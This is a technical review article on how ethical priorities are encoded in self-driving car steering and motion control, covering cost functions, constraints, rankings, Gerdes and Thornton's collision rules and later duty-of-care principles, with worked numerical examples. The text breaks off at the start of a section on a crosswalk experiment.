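# Ethical preferences in the steering and motion control of self-driving vehicles

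## How a self-driving car steers and where a preference can enter

Software drives a self-driving car by reading its sensors and setting the steering, brakes and motor many times a second. Usually the software's aims agree, and the car can keep its lane, obey the speed limit and stay clear of everyone at once. Sometimes they conflict. A parked van may block half the lane when the only way past crosses a solid line, or a cyclist on one side and an oncoming car on the other may both need room, so that giving more to one leaves less for the other. An ethical preference is a stated priority for such cases, about whom or what the car should protect or which rules it should follow.

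Engineers have to translate an ethical priority from words into a number, a limit or an order of calculation somewhere in the processing between the sensors and the wheels.

### One cycle of the loop

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the classical software as a chain of modules. Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb 30 m ahead of a car travelling at 10 m/s. Perception software uses the sensor data to detect an object, estimate its position and velocity, and classify it as probably a person walking towards the lane. Prediction software projects that movement several seconds ahead and predicts that the person will be in the car's path. The planner, which chooses the path and speed for the next few seconds, compares slowing down with moving over. The motion controller turns the chosen path and speed into commands for steering, throttle and brakes, and the tyres turn those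 into forces on the road. A fraction of a second later, the sensors deliver new measurements and the cycle repeats.

Errors in one stage carry over to later stages. If perception labels a pedestrian as a signpost, a later rule that gives priority to pedestrians will not apply to that person.

Planning and control usually run at different speeds. *Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture* (Polack, Altché and colleagues, 2018) describes a design that updates the plan 10 times a second and the control commands 100 times a second. The paper notes that the controller in such a design usually ignores obstacles and follows the planned path on the assumption that the path is safe. So a preference about people normally has to be built into the planner. Some designs plan and control in one step, which avoids plans the car cannot physically follow but requires solving the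 whole problem at the controller's faster rate.

Many newer systems replace the chain with a single neural network trained on driving data, an approach called end-to-end learning. According to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), even these systems mostly produce a path, because other software can check it for collisions or discomfort before a controller follows it. *Beyond Planning* (2026) adds that these controllers are still the classical kind.

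### Predicting the car's own motion

To compare manoeuvres, a planner has to compute where the car will go for a given speed and steering angle. The common tool is the bicycle model, which merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one. Pickering and Burnham (2022), in *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making*, write its kinematic version, the one without tyre forces, as three equations:

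dx/dt = v cos θ

dy/dt = v sin θ

dθ/dt = (v / L) tan δ

Here x and y give the car's position, v is its speed, θ its heading, L its wheelbase (the distance between the axles), and δ the angle of the front wheel. The first two equations mean that the car moves in the direction it points. The third means that it turns faster at higher speed, with a sharper wheel angle, or with a shorter wheelbase.

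The model assumes that the wheels never slide sideways, an assumption that soon fails as speed increases. Pickering and Burnham's worked example has a wheelbase of 2.55 m, a wheel angle of 0.15 radians (8.6 degrees) and a starting speed of 20 m/s. Following that curve requires a sideways acceleration of v² tan δ / L, or about 24 m/s², but tyres on a dry road can supply only about 10 m/s². Braking lowers the speed to 17.3 m/s by the moment of impact, when the curve would still require about 18 m/s². A real car would therefore slide wide of the path the model calculates.

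Polack and colleagues compared the kinematic model with a much more detailed simulated car and concluded that the simpler model holds while sideways acceleration stays below 0.5μg, half the available grip. Here μ is the road's friction coefficient, which is near 1 when the road is dry, and g is gravitational acceleration. For Pickering and Burnham's car at 20 m/s, that limit allows a wheel angle of less than 2 degrees.

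The dynamic version of the model adds the tyre forces. It tracks how fast the car is slipping sideways and how fast it is rotating, and uses Newton's second law to update both from the force at each axle. *Dodging the Moose* (Gharavi, Baldi and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which the sideways force depends on the slip angle, the difference between where a tyre points and where it actually travels. As the slip angle grows, the force rises to a peak and then drops a little, so the model can represent a car that no longer goes where its front wheels point. The dynamic model takes more computing, and the car must estimate the road friction and its own sideways slip while it drives.

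### Choosing the inputs: model predictive control

Model predictive control (MPC) uses a model of the vehicle to choose its control inputs. In Polack and colleagues' planner, each cycle starts from the car's measured state and predicts the car's motion over the next 3 seconds in steps of 0.2 seconds. An optimiser searches for the sequence of accelerations and steering movements with the lowest score. In standard MPC, the car applies only the first input of that sequence, then measures its state and solves again.

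The score comes from a cost function. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, give about the simplest one for steering:

J = C₁ Σ e(i)² + C₂ Σ |δ(j+1) − δ(j)|

The first sum adds up the squares of the predicted distances e from the desired path at a series of points, so large errors count disproportionately. The second adds up the changes in steering angle. The designer chooses the weights C₁ and C₂.

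In an invented example, a car can return to its path by a sharp manoeuvre, with squared errors adding up to 0.10 and steering changes adding up to 0.20, or by a gentle one, with sums of 0.22 and 0.05. The controller multiplies the error sum by C₁ and the steering sum by C₂, adds the results, and chooses the manoeuvre with the lower total. With C₁ = 1 and C₂ = 0.5, the totals are 0.20 for the sharp manoeuvre and 0.245 for the gentle one, so the car turns sharply. If C₂ is 1 instead, with the same car on the same road, the totals are 0.30 and 0.27, so the car turns gently.

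Gharavi and colleagues give a similar example with an obstacle 1 m wide and 1 m ahead of a car moving at 5 m/s. Their cost function penalizes closeness to the obstacle, instability, departure from the desired speed, and steering effort. With equal weights, the best response is 53% of maximum steering and no braking. When they double the weight on the obstacle and reduce the weights on speed and steering effort, the best response becomes full steering and 35% of maximum braking.

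### Limits and rankings

In a cost function, a large enough improvement in one term can outweigh a worse result in any other. Gerdes and Thornton think this suits comfort and steering effort but not collisions with pedestrians. A collision could be weighted a million times as heavily as a turn of the wheel, but weights that far apart can cause numerical problems and produce extreme or jumpy control inputs. They propose instead a hard constraint, a limit that every accepted solution must satisfy. The optimiser then accepts only paths that miss the pedestrian, however abrupt the steering.

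If every path breaks at least one hard constraint, the problem has no solution, but the car still has to do something. Designers usually handle this with soft constraints. A soft constraint relaxes the limit g ≤ 0 on a quantity g to g ≤ s, where s is a slack variable that cannot be negative, and adds a penalty on s to the cost function. The slack measures how far the car exceeds the limit.

Whether a penalty can keep the car behind a lane marking depends on its shape as well as its weight. Suppose that crossing the marking by s metres lowers the rest of the controller's objective by 2 units per metre. With a squared penalty ws², the total −2s + ws² is lowest at s = 1/w. A weight of 100 leaves the car 1 cm over the line and a weight of 1,000 leaves it 1 mm over, but no finite weight prevents the crossing entirely. With a linear penalty ws, any weight above 2 keeps the car behind the line.

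Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, chose the squared form anyway because their solver ran more reliably with it. Their controller treats only the physical limits on acceleration, steering and speed as hard constraints. Avoiding collisions is a soft constraint, in the tier with the largest penalty, above traffic rules, comfort and efficiency. They acknowledge that this only biases the car towards the higher tiers, so a large enough gain in comfort can still outweigh a small loss of safety.

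A lexicographic order rules out trading one criterion against another. It works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. Suppose a planner scores each manoeuvre by risk to pedestrians, then damage, then delay, with lower scores being better. A manoeuvre scoring (0.10, 9, 9) beats one scoring (0.11, 0, 0), because no saving in damage or delay can make up for the extra 0.01 of risk. Whether this is desirable depends largely on how far one trusts the risk estimates to be accurate to two decimal places.

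To apply such an order, the software minimises the top aim, adds a constraint that keeps it at that minimum, and repeats this for each lower aim in turn. *Hierarchical Task Model Predictive Control for Sequential Mobile Manipulation Tasks* (2026) describes the same procedure for robots that move and handle objects. With L ranked levels and a final performance cost, the procedure takes L + 1 optimisations per cycle, which is a lot of computation for a tenth of a second.

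Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC*, show that one well-chosen set of weights can sometimes reproduce a ranking in a single pass, at least for convex problems, a well-behaved class that driving fits only approximately. The usual rule, which makes each tier's weight ten times the next, was a poor guide. In nine of the eleven kinds of driving scene they calibrated, the suitable weights were nearly equal across tiers. No single set stayed valid through a whole driving episode, and the typical set had already failed at the next moment they sampled. So a designer who wants a true ranking has to compute it as a ranking, or keep checking that the weights still reproduce one.

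A rulebook, which is a list of rules with a stated priority among them, can also express both weights and rankings. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) points out that giving every rule equal priority produces the ordinary weighted sum. Putting the rules in a strict order produces the lexicographic case.

### Four places for a preference

A designer can use a cost weight to protect a cyclist whom the car is about to overtake, so that the score worsens as the gap shrinks. The car can then pass slightly closer if a passenger is in a hurry. A constraint could instead require 1.5 m of clearance, and the car would wait behind the cyclist if the road were too narrow. With a ranking, the software would minimise the danger to the cyclist before taking the delay into account.

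The estimate of harm or risk is the least visible of the four places where a preference can enter. Harm here means the estimated severity of injury if a given collision happens, and risk is harm multiplied by the probability of that collision. If the formula understates how badly a collision at 10 m/s would injure a cyclist, the car will pass too close even if every weight and ranking looks fair.

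Papers on this subject often use two terms from moral philosophy, "utilitarian" and "deontological". A utilitarian choice has the best total outcome for everyone it affects. For a car, that usually means the manoeuvre with the least expected injury, whoever suffers it. A deontological choice follows a duty or rule, such as never steering into a bystander, even when breaking it would mean less injury in total. Pickering and Burnham use "deontological" more narrowly, for a car that stays on course and does not steer at all. Gerdes and Thornton liken cost functions to outcome-based theories and constraints to duty-based ones.

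### When steering is an option at all

Much of the ethical debate is about a car choosing what to steer towards. The car has that choice only if steering can change the outcome in the time left, and simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of when it can.

Suppose the tyres can deliver an acceleration a of 8 m/s² in any direction and the car must move d = 2 m sideways to clear a stationary obstacle. Stopping from speed v takes a distance of v²/(2a). Moving 2 m sideways takes a time of √(2d/a), about 0.7 seconds, during which the car travels v√(2d/a). Braking distance grows with the square of speed, while swerving distance grows in proportion to speed, so swerving takes less distance above about 11 m/s, or 41 km/h. At 20 m/s the car needs 25 m to stop and 14 m to swerve. The same geometry applies to human drivers. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025)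 notes that braking is generally the more feasible way to avoid a collision at low speed, and steering at high speed.

The estimate makes swerving look easier than it is because it ignores the delay before the car responds. It also has the car still moving sideways at almost 6 m/s as it passes the obstacle, so the car must then straighten up. Finally, it assumes that all the tires' grip is available for steering. *VLM-CASE* (2026) gives the real limit as a friction circle, √(aₓ² + aᵧ²) ≤ μg, where aₓ is acceleration along the car and aᵧ is acceleration across it. If grip limits total acceleration to 8 m/s², a car braking at 5 m/s² has only about 6.2 m/s² left for steering.

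Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, use more cautious figures: a 0.3-second reaction delay, braking of up to 10 m/s², and sideways acceleration of up to 5 m/s², a limit set partly because of the risk of rolling over. Using these figures in the same calculation changes the result considerably.

| Assumptions, for a 2 m sideways move | Braking from 20 m/s | Swerving at 20 m/s | Swerving is shorter above |
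|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² in either direction, no delay | 25 m | 14 m | 11 m/s |
| The same, with the car straight again at the obstacle | 25 m | 20 m | 16 m/s |
| Limits and delay from Kaul and colleagues | 26 m | 24 m | 18 m/s |
| The same, with the car straight again at the obstacle | 26 m | 31 m | 25 m/s |

In the last row, a car at 72 km/h does better to brake than to swerve. No row is right for every car, since a driver can sometimes straighten up alongside the obstacle, but the rows show how much the case for swerving depends on assumptions about grip and room.

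Simulation gives a more favourable result for steering in at least one layout. In *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026) simulated a truck blocking a dry road at a T-junction, using 1,165 combinations of speed, from 30 to 72 km/h, and warning time. Braking alone avoided the collision in 45% of the combinations, and evasive steering did so in 81%. With 0.7 seconds of warning or less, no strategy avoided the collision in more than 27% of cases. With more than 1.3 seconds, steering always avoided it.

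Arab and colleagues also report that braking alone was never enough above about 56 km/h. That is hard to reconcile with their own stopping formula, which implies that a car at 56 km/h on a dry road needs only about 0.8 seconds of warning, so the threshold probably reflects how they modelled the junction and the brakes. Their friction result fits the formula better. With one second of warning and μ below 0.3, roughly the friction of packed snow or ice, the car could not avoid the truck at any speed they tried. Steering also needs enough room. The ordinary swerve always failed in the narrow gap and always worked in the wide one, though that comparison rests on eight tests.

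### How researchers test these designs

Researchers have tested many of the ethical designs only in scripted simulations. They build one scene, such as a barrier and two pedestrians on a straight road, and run a vehicle model through it. Everything about the scene is known, including facts that no sensor could supply.

Other tests start from recordings of real traffic. In replayed traffic, the other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the test car does. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) defends replay for testing because every system faces the same conditions and the result does not depend on how well the other drivers are modelled. But replay becomes unrealistic once the test car departs from what the recorded driver did. In *AETHER*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested four learned driving systems in replayed traffic and in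 traffic that could react. Under replay, 39 to 47% of episodes ended in a collision, mostly because a recorded car drove into the back of the test car. When the other vehicles could react, collisions that were not the test car's fault fell from 195 to 9 in 656 episodes, while those that were its fault did not change significantly. A car that slows for a pedestrian where the recorded driver did not is therefore more likely to be hit from behind under replay, because the car following it does not react.

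One weakness of simulated traffic that reacts to the self-driving car is that someone must decide how it reacts, usually by choosing a simple car-following rule. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces that rule with behaviour learned from data to try to make the test fairer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not checked their reacting traffic against real driving.

Scoring can also distort results. In their study of tiered slacks, Hajieghrary and colleagues tested their controller on 150 recorded scenes. On safety and traffic rules, its score was within 0.04 percentage points of the human drivers' score. On two measures of resemblance to the recorded path, it scored 10 points worse. If a benchmark combines the two kinds of measure, a car will lose points for having different priorities from the recorded driver.

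UN News (2026) reported in June that a new UN regulation on automated driving requires manufacturers to show results from simulation, track testing and real-world trials. Track tests include the delays and tyre behaviour of an actual car. Gharavi and colleagues drove a 925 kg electric car on a campus field at 5 to 7 m/s and had it avoid obstacles that appeared suddenly. The onboard computer had time for only ten optimiser iterations per plan, and under this limit model predictive control (MPC) tended to oversteer. In the hardest case, with 1.4 seconds of warning, MPC found no workable path, and a precomputed maximum-steering manoeuvre took the car past the obstacle. At 7 m/s, a car that can brake at 8 m/s² would stop in about 3 m, so the tests show how the software handles a sudden swerve but not whether swerving was better than braking.

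## Costs and constraints in a steering controller: the Stanford test vehicle

Gerdes and Thornton, mechanical engineers at Stanford University, worked out which ethical preferences belong in a controller's cost function and which should be constraints. They made avoiding collisions a constraint and obeying traffic law a cost. Gerdes has since revised both choices, but later designers still start from the original scheme or argue against it.

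### One cost for everything

In principle a single cost function could cover everything that can go wrong in a crash. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, writes down a basic version:

f(X) = Σ s(x) P(x | X)

Here X is a path the car could take, x is one possible outcome, P(x | X) is the probability of that outcome on that path, and s(x) is its severity.

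In Goodall's example, a car is on a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can drive off the bridge, hit the bus head-on, or try to squeeze past on the right. Squeezing past avoids a crash if the bus swings back in time, but otherwise causes a worse crash than hitting the bus head-on. With invented severities of 10 for leaving the bridge, 5 for the head-on crash and 8 for a failed squeeze, squeezing past is the best choice as long as the bus has less than a 62.5% chance of staying in the car's lane. Above that, the car should drive into the bus. Goodall considers assigning severities the hardest part morally, because it requires putting death, injury and property damage on one scale.

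Even with perfect estimates, the formula can give answers that most people would reject. If a car must hit one of two motorcyclists and only one wears a helmet, it steers toward the helmeted rider, who is more likely to survive. Similarly, if it must hit one of two cars, it steers toward the one with the better safety rating, or toward the cheaper one if s is in dollars. Goodall objects that people who paid for protection become the targets. Gerdes and Thornton add that cars programmed this way would discourage people from wearing helmets, so a policy that reduces injury in each crash could increase it overall.

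They also find it hard to say whose injuries the cost should include. A car that minimises harm to everyone will sometimes sacrifice its own passengers, and few people would want to own one. But a cost based mainly on passengers' injuries would do little to steer the car away from pedestrians, since hitting a pedestrian usually hurts the passengers less than hitting another car does.

A car also can't steer toward someone because they are wearing a helmet unless it can recognise the helmet. Gerdes and Thornton compare a photograph of a street with a laser scanner's view of it, in which a person can make out far less. Software that classifies pedestrians and cyclists makes mistakes and may miss a person's posture or which way they are facing. Gerdes and Thornton doubt that detailed injury probabilities are very useful when the car is unsure what the objects around it are.

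The first phase of Goodall's own proposal still aims to minimise damage, under openly agreed rules: injury is better than death, property damage is better than injury, and vulnerable road users come first. Where the rules conflict or don't cover a situation, the car should brake and evade.

### Three rules about collisions

Gerdes and Thornton keep the priority for vulnerable people and drop the injury calculation. Borrowing the form of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, they propose three rules:

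1. The car should not collide with a pedestrian or cyclist.
2. The car should not collide with another vehicle, unless avoiding that collision would break rule 1.
3. The car should not collide with any other object, unless avoiding that collision would break rule 1 or 2.

To apply these rules, the car only has to sort objects into three categories. Gerdes and Thornton thought the sensors of 2016 could do this, with some errors. The rules also limit what the car is responsible for, because they only require it to avoid colliding with things itself. Asimov's first law, by contrast, forbids a robot to let a person come to harm through inaction, which could oblige a car to drive into somebody else's accident to protect a stranger.

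These rules will sometimes make the car choose the worse outcome. Gerdes and Thornton concede that a minor injury to a pedestrian might cost society less than serious property damage, yet under the rules the car may not injure the pedestrian to prevent the damage. They think people might accept this in return for cars that clearly put human life first, given that a well-designed car would rarely face an unavoidable collision.

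In the controller, each rule becomes a constraint with its own slack variable s. An unavoidable collision is an infeasible problem, meaning that every path breaks at least one constraint, so the optimiser allows some slack and adds a penalty to the cost:

W₁s₁ + W₂s₂ + W₃s₃, with W₁ > W₂ > W₃

If a collision-free path exists and the penalties are steep enough, every s is zero and the car follows the rules. If no such path exists, the car takes the path with the smallest total penalty. Gerdes and Thornton describe the controller as a hybrid, because it is rule-based when a path satisfies the rules and outcome-based when none does.

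The hybrid enforces the rules less strictly than their wording suggests. Suppose s is the overlap in metres between the car's path and whatever is in its way, with W₁ = 100 for a pedestrian and W₂ = 10 for a vehicle. A path that clips a pedestrian by 10 cm has a cost of 10, and a path that hits a car with a 1.5 m overlap has a cost of 15, so the controller chooses to clip the pedestrian. The cost also doesn't depend on speed, so a 10 cm overlap counts the same at walking pace as at 50 km/h. A strict ranking, which needs no weights, would solve the first problem but still wouldn't account for speed.

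### Why enormous weights cause trouble

Trying to repair this by raising W₁ to a million causes numerical problems, as a toy cost of x² + 1,000,000y² shows, where x is steering effort and y is overlap with a pedestrian. An optimiser moves downhill towards the lowest point of the cost, which here is shaped like a valley with an almost flat floor and almost vertical walls. The simplest method, gradient descent, changes each variable in proportion to the slope. If the step size is above one millionth, it bounces from wall to wall, further each time, but with smaller steps it needs at least about 350,000 iterations to halve x.

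Practical solvers also use the curvature of the valley and need far fewer iterations. But they have to solve equations whose coefficients differ by a factor of a million, which can lose around six of the roughly seven significant digits that single-precision arithmetic carries.

Sensor noise would be a problem even with a perfect computer. If the pedestrian's estimated position shifts 1 cm into the car's path, the cost in the toy example rises by 100. Almost any steering movement adds less cost than that, so the car jerks the wheel in response to noise. Gerdes and Thornton compare such large weights to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the penalty for wrongly disbelieving is so great.

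A hard constraint removes the very large weight from the formula, although a car driving along the edge of a constraint will still steer abruptly when the edge moves. Adding a heavily weighted slack variable puts a very large weight back. Designers therefore have to choose weights large enough to protect people but small enough for the solver to handle.

### Traffic law as a cost

Gerdes and Thornton consider adding a fourth rule, which would tell the car to obey traffic law unless this conflicts with the first three, but decide against it because of how people drive. Drivers roll through stop signs, slightly exceed the speed limit, and cross a double yellow line (the American marking for no overtaking) to get round a double-parked car. Google's early self-driving cars got stuck at four-way stops while they waited for other drivers to come to a complete halt. Gerdes and Thornton conclude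 that drivers treat a traffic law as one more cost, and weigh the chance of a ticket against the time saved.

How people treat the law doesn't settle how a machine should treat it, and Gerdes and Thornton admit that a car programmed to bend the law is "somewhat unsettling". They defend the idea because automated cars will share the road with human drivers who expect some looseness, and a car that allowed none would hold them up and lose public support.

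### The blocked lane

The simulations tested this choice on a straight two-lane road with a shoulder on the right and an obstacle blocking the car's lane. When both lane boundaries were hard constraints, or carried a very high penalty for crossing, the car braked and stayed behind the obstacle. That may be safest for the car itself, but it adds to the obstruction for traffic behind. When the boundaries were soft and the penalty for crossing the centre line was low, as in a passing zone, the car went round on the left. When the oncoming lane was too hazardous, it used the shoulder.

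Gerdes and Thornton's chapter does not give the weights, but invented ones can show how the choice works. Their steering cost function penalises path error and steering changes, so it cannot by itself make the car pass an obstacle. A car stopped in the middle of its lane has no path error and is not steering, so it incurs no penalty for waiting. To make the car pass, the designer has to penalise standing still as well.

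Say the car has stopped behind a van, and its controller looks 10 seconds ahead and adds up costs once a second. Standing still costs 5 a second, or 50 in total. To pass, the car spends 4 seconds driving 2.5 m to the left of its lane centre, which puts it 1.5 m over the line. With a weight of 1 on squared path error, that deviation costs 4 × 2.5² = 25. Each metre over the line costs w per second, which adds 4 × 1.5 × w = 6w. The steering cost is small enough to leave out. The car crosses if

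25 + 6w < 50

which means that w has to be below about 4.2. If passing on the shoulder involves the same distances, changing the two boundary weights reproduces all three of the simulated outcomes.

| Illustrative weights | Wait | Cross the line | Use the shoulder | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line 1, shoulder 3 (passing zone) | 50 | 31 | 43 | Crosses the line |
| Line 10, shoulder 3 (no passing) | 50 | 85 | 43 | Uses the shoulder |
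| Line 10, shoulder 10 | 50 | 85 | 85 | Waits |

The threshold depends on how far ahead the controller predicts. With a 5-second prediction, waiting has a cost of 25 and the car never crosses, however small w is. With a 20-second prediction, waiting has a cost of 100 and the car crosses whenever w is below 12.5. An engineer who shortens the prediction to save computing time also makes the car more likely to obey the law, perhaps without realizing it.

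This controller also ignores how long the car has been waiting. With w = 5, it makes the same comparison every cycle and waits until the van leaves, however long that takes. A designer could make the penalty for standing still increase with the time already spent stopped. Gerdes and Thornton suggest something similar for the shoulder, which the car could use only after it has stopped and found no other way to move.

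The constraint against hitting other vehicles stays in force throughout, so the car pulls out only if the oncoming lane is clear. But the constraint covers only vehicles the car has detected. Where the car can't see far enough to detect oncoming traffic in time, Gerdes and Thornton would keep a high penalty on crossing the line, however much the passengers want to get moving.

### From simulation to a test vehicle

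*Incorporating Ethical Considerations Into Automated Vehicle Control* (Thornton, Pan and colleagues, 2017) developed the approach into a model predictive controller. *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations* (Thornton, 2018) reports experiments with a real automated vehicle on an obstructed two-lane road with a double yellow line. The controller handled the steering, and Thornton used the runs to compare design choices for following the path, avoiding obstacles and obeying traffic law. The thesis also covers a separate experiment on slowing down at a crosswalk.

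The experiments went beyond drawings and simulations by having a real vehicle solve the problem while moving, but they can't show which weights are right. For that, Thornton turns to virtue ethics, which concerns what a good person in a given role would do. Gerdes and Thornton had already suggested that an automated taxi might put more weight on comfort, as a good chauffeur would, and that an automated ambulance might leave more room around pedestrians, in keeping with a doctor's duty to do no harm. This approach gives a designer a reason to raise or lower a weight, but it doesn't specify the value.

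Every automated vehicle that Gerdes and Thornton knew of had an emergency switch that returned control to the driver. The switch gives human commands priority over all three collision rules, but a driver who has been doing something else may not have time to understand the situation before the collision. Gerdes and Thornton leave open whether a car that predicts a crash should hand over control.

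### Predictable motion instead of comparisons

In *Coordinated Control Design for Ethical Maneuvering of Autonomous Vehicles*, Németh (2023) removes the ranking between pedestrians and vehicles. Németh, a control engineer in Budapest who was also a doctoral student in New Testament studies, draws five requirements from Protestant ethics. The controller should achieve the best motion it can, and its designers should be open about its limits. The car should follow the same traffic rules as human drivers, treat all road users alike, and avoid drawing new people into a dangerous situation. In Németh's view, a car that breaks a rule because it has calculated a better result commits the sin of hubris.

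The cost function penalises distance from the reference path, driving below the speed limit, and steering:

J = Σ [Q₁(y_ref − y)² + Q₂(v_max − v)² + Q₃δ²]

Here y is the car's sideways position, v its speed, δ its steering angle, and the Qs are weights. The ethical requirements are constraints. The car must stay on the road, even if the pavement is empty, and it must pass every obstacle on one side or the other. The constraints represent a child and an oncoming car in the same way, except for their size and speed.

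Choosing whether to pass obstacles on the left or right is hard for an optimiser because each obstacle doubles the number of combinations to check. Németh therefore uses a path planner to find a collision-free route first, by growing a tree of randomly sampled paths, and then uses model predictive control to follow it. If the planner finds no route, the car brakes as hard as it can and keeps straight. It may still hit someone, but people can see where it is heading and get out of the way.

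In the simulations, a child ran into the road in front of the automated car while another car approached in the opposite lane. The automated car, limited to 40 km/h, steered left and passed between the two. It also did so at 60 and 80 km/h. In a second layout, it passed the child on the right without touching the pavement. In a third, two pedestrians blocked the way, so the car braked in a straight line and stopped after about 1.4 seconds.

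That stop implies a braking distance of roughly 8 m from 40 km/h. In the first layout, the car passed between the child and the other car 0.7 to 1.1 seconds after the start, about 8 to 12 m down the road. Braking alone might therefore have stopped the car in time, or nearly so. The controller steered through the gap because the cost function penalises low speed and does not reward extra distance from the child beyond a fixed margin. At the 80 km/h setting, the plotted speed never falls below 70 km/h.

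The vehicle model is also idealized, because tyre force in its dynamic bicycle model grows in proportion to slip angle and the tyres never run out of grip. Its 4.5 m wheelbase would suit a large van better than a car. Németh also assumes error-free sensing and pedestrians who don't react, and names both as problems for later work. The assumption about pedestrians matters most here, because the argument for braking in a straight line is that people will see the car coming and move.

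### From a cost back to a rule

Gerdes changed his position on traffic law in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022), a paper with Ford collaborators. The paper argues that it is a mistake to treat the traffic code as one consideration to balance against others. The code is only part of the law. Court decisions and jury instructions also place a duty of care on drivers, who must take reasonable care not to injure other road users, and they already cover many of the cases that seem to call for a trade-off.

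The necessity defence can excuse breaking a law to prevent something worse. In Florida, the danger must be real and imminent, there must be no reasonable legal alternative, and the harm avoided must outweigh the harm done. A Texas appeals court similarly held that drivers commit no offence by leaving their lane if this is a prudent way to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed from a bike lane. D'Amato and colleagues found no such defence for ordinary speeding, however common it is.

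They turn this into a short set of principles for the car:

- It must keep its duty of care to every road user, and may not breach its duty to one person to resolve a conflict with another.
- It may break a traffic rule only to avoid or lessen an imminent collision, when no lawful manoeuvre would work and it breaches no duty to anyone else.
- Otherwise it must obey every explicit rule.
- Where a rule calls for judgement, it may choose what keeps traffic moving, provided the risk is reasonable.

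For the blocked lane, the wording of the local law now matters more than the weight w. If the law lets drivers cross the centre line to get round an obstruction, the car may treat a double-parked vehicle as one and cross when it is reasonably safe. If the law forbids crossing, the car waits, and a manufacturer who thinks the rule is pointless should raise it with the regulator. D'Amato and colleagues see a public benefit in this, because cars that obey the law change their behaviour when legislators change a rule, while human drivers may not.

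The first principle also overturns part of the three-rule hierarchy. The older rules allowed a car to hit another vehicle to avoid a cyclist. Under the new ones, a car must brake and steer as hard as it physically can if a cyclist swerves in front of it, but it may not swerve into an oncoming driver who has done nothing wrong. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), Gerdes argues that drivers who follow the rules of the road are entitled to expect that no one will steer into them, and that no system can reliably predict who would be hurt, or how badly.

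The second ground weakens as prediction improves, so the principle has to rest mainly on the first, which leads to hard cases. The car must hit a cyclist at speed rather than scrape a lawfully driven car, even if the scrape would almost certainly hurt nobody. The person who "caused" the conflict may be a small child. And if two pedestrians step out at once, the car owes both the same duty, and the principle gives it no way to choose between them.

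D'Amato and colleagues define three zones around the car for the planner. The outermost is for comfort. If others stay outside it, the car never has to brake or steer sharply. The middle zone marks the smallest distance that satisfies the duty of care, given the car's braking ability, the road surface and what others can reasonably expect. The innermost is the collision zone, which is the car's own outline plus a margin for sensor error. Someone entering the middle zone does not by itself justify breaking a traffic rule, because a collision may not be imminent. D'Amato and colleagues also warn that making the middle zone too large could rule out a safe swerve. According to Stanford HAI, Ford was using the work in early 2023 to write requirements for its automated vehicles.

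### Scoring a path by the reasons of those it affects

Other researchers have gone back to weighing. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, begin with a real case in which a Tesla in self-driving mode stayed behind a slow cyclist on a road with double yellow lines while a human driver overtook illegally. They propose a way to check a planner's output by scoring each candidate path T from the viewpoint of everyone with a stake in it:

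S(T) = B(w) Σ wᵢ Fᵢ(T)

Fᵢ is how well the path satisfies stakeholder i, from 0 to 1, averaged over the manoeuvre, and wᵢ is that stakeholder's weight. The stakeholders are a policymaker who wants the car to keep to its lane, a driver who wants to save time, and a cyclist who wants space and dislikes having a car close behind for long. B(w) is a balance factor that equals 1 when all the weights are equal and falls to 0 when any weight is 0.

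In the simulation, a cyclist rides at 5 km/h on an empty road with a 30 km/h limit. The car can stay behind or overtake with a small, medium or large gap. With equal weights, overtaking with the small gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest.

That result depends heavily on the shape of the scoring functions. The policymaker's satisfaction falls by about 18% for each metre the car is over the line, and the driver's falls by about 18% for each second stuck behind the cyclist once patience runs out. If a manoeuvre lasts 20 seconds and, for illustration, the driver's patience lasts 5 seconds, spending 4 seconds 1.5 m over the line leaves the policymaker's score at about 0.95, while following the cyclist for the full 20 seconds cuts the driver's to about 0.49. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that a police officer might see compliance as all or nothing, in which case the same 4 seconds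 would reduce the policymaker's score to 0.80.

The balance factor is meant to stop designers from ignoring anyone, but it can't affect which path scores best because it depends only on the weights and so multiplies all four scores by the same number. The published example also doesn't match the formula, which gives a balance of about 0.40 for weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, not the reported 0.487.

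When the researchers varied the weights, small changes could abruptly switch which option won. The small gap won when the driver had the most weight, the large gap when the cyclist did, and staying behind when the policymaker did. The researchers describe no case in which the medium gap, intended as the compromise, won outright. They don't recommend any particular weights, but suggest that a regulator could use the scores to examine a car's priorities without seeing its source code.

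Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, asked 18 specialists in automated driving about a similar scene. The passenger is heading to an important meeting, the cyclist is riding at half the car's speed and the opposite lane is empty. The specialists consistently put safety first and were flexible about the double yellow line. Their views are closer to Gerdes and Thornton's original position than to the one Gerdes later took with Ford. Twelve of the 18 were academics, and only one specialised in law.

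## Slowing for a pedestrian who may be hidden: the Stanford crosswalk experiment

The controllers described so far respond to people and vehicles that the sensors have already detected. But when a van is parked just before a crosswalk, the car has to choose its speed before its sensors can detect whether someone is crossing behind the van. California law requires drivers to yield to a pedestrian in a marked crosswalk, even if a van blocks the view. Yet a car that stopped at every blocked view would hold up traffic, mostly when no one was crossing.

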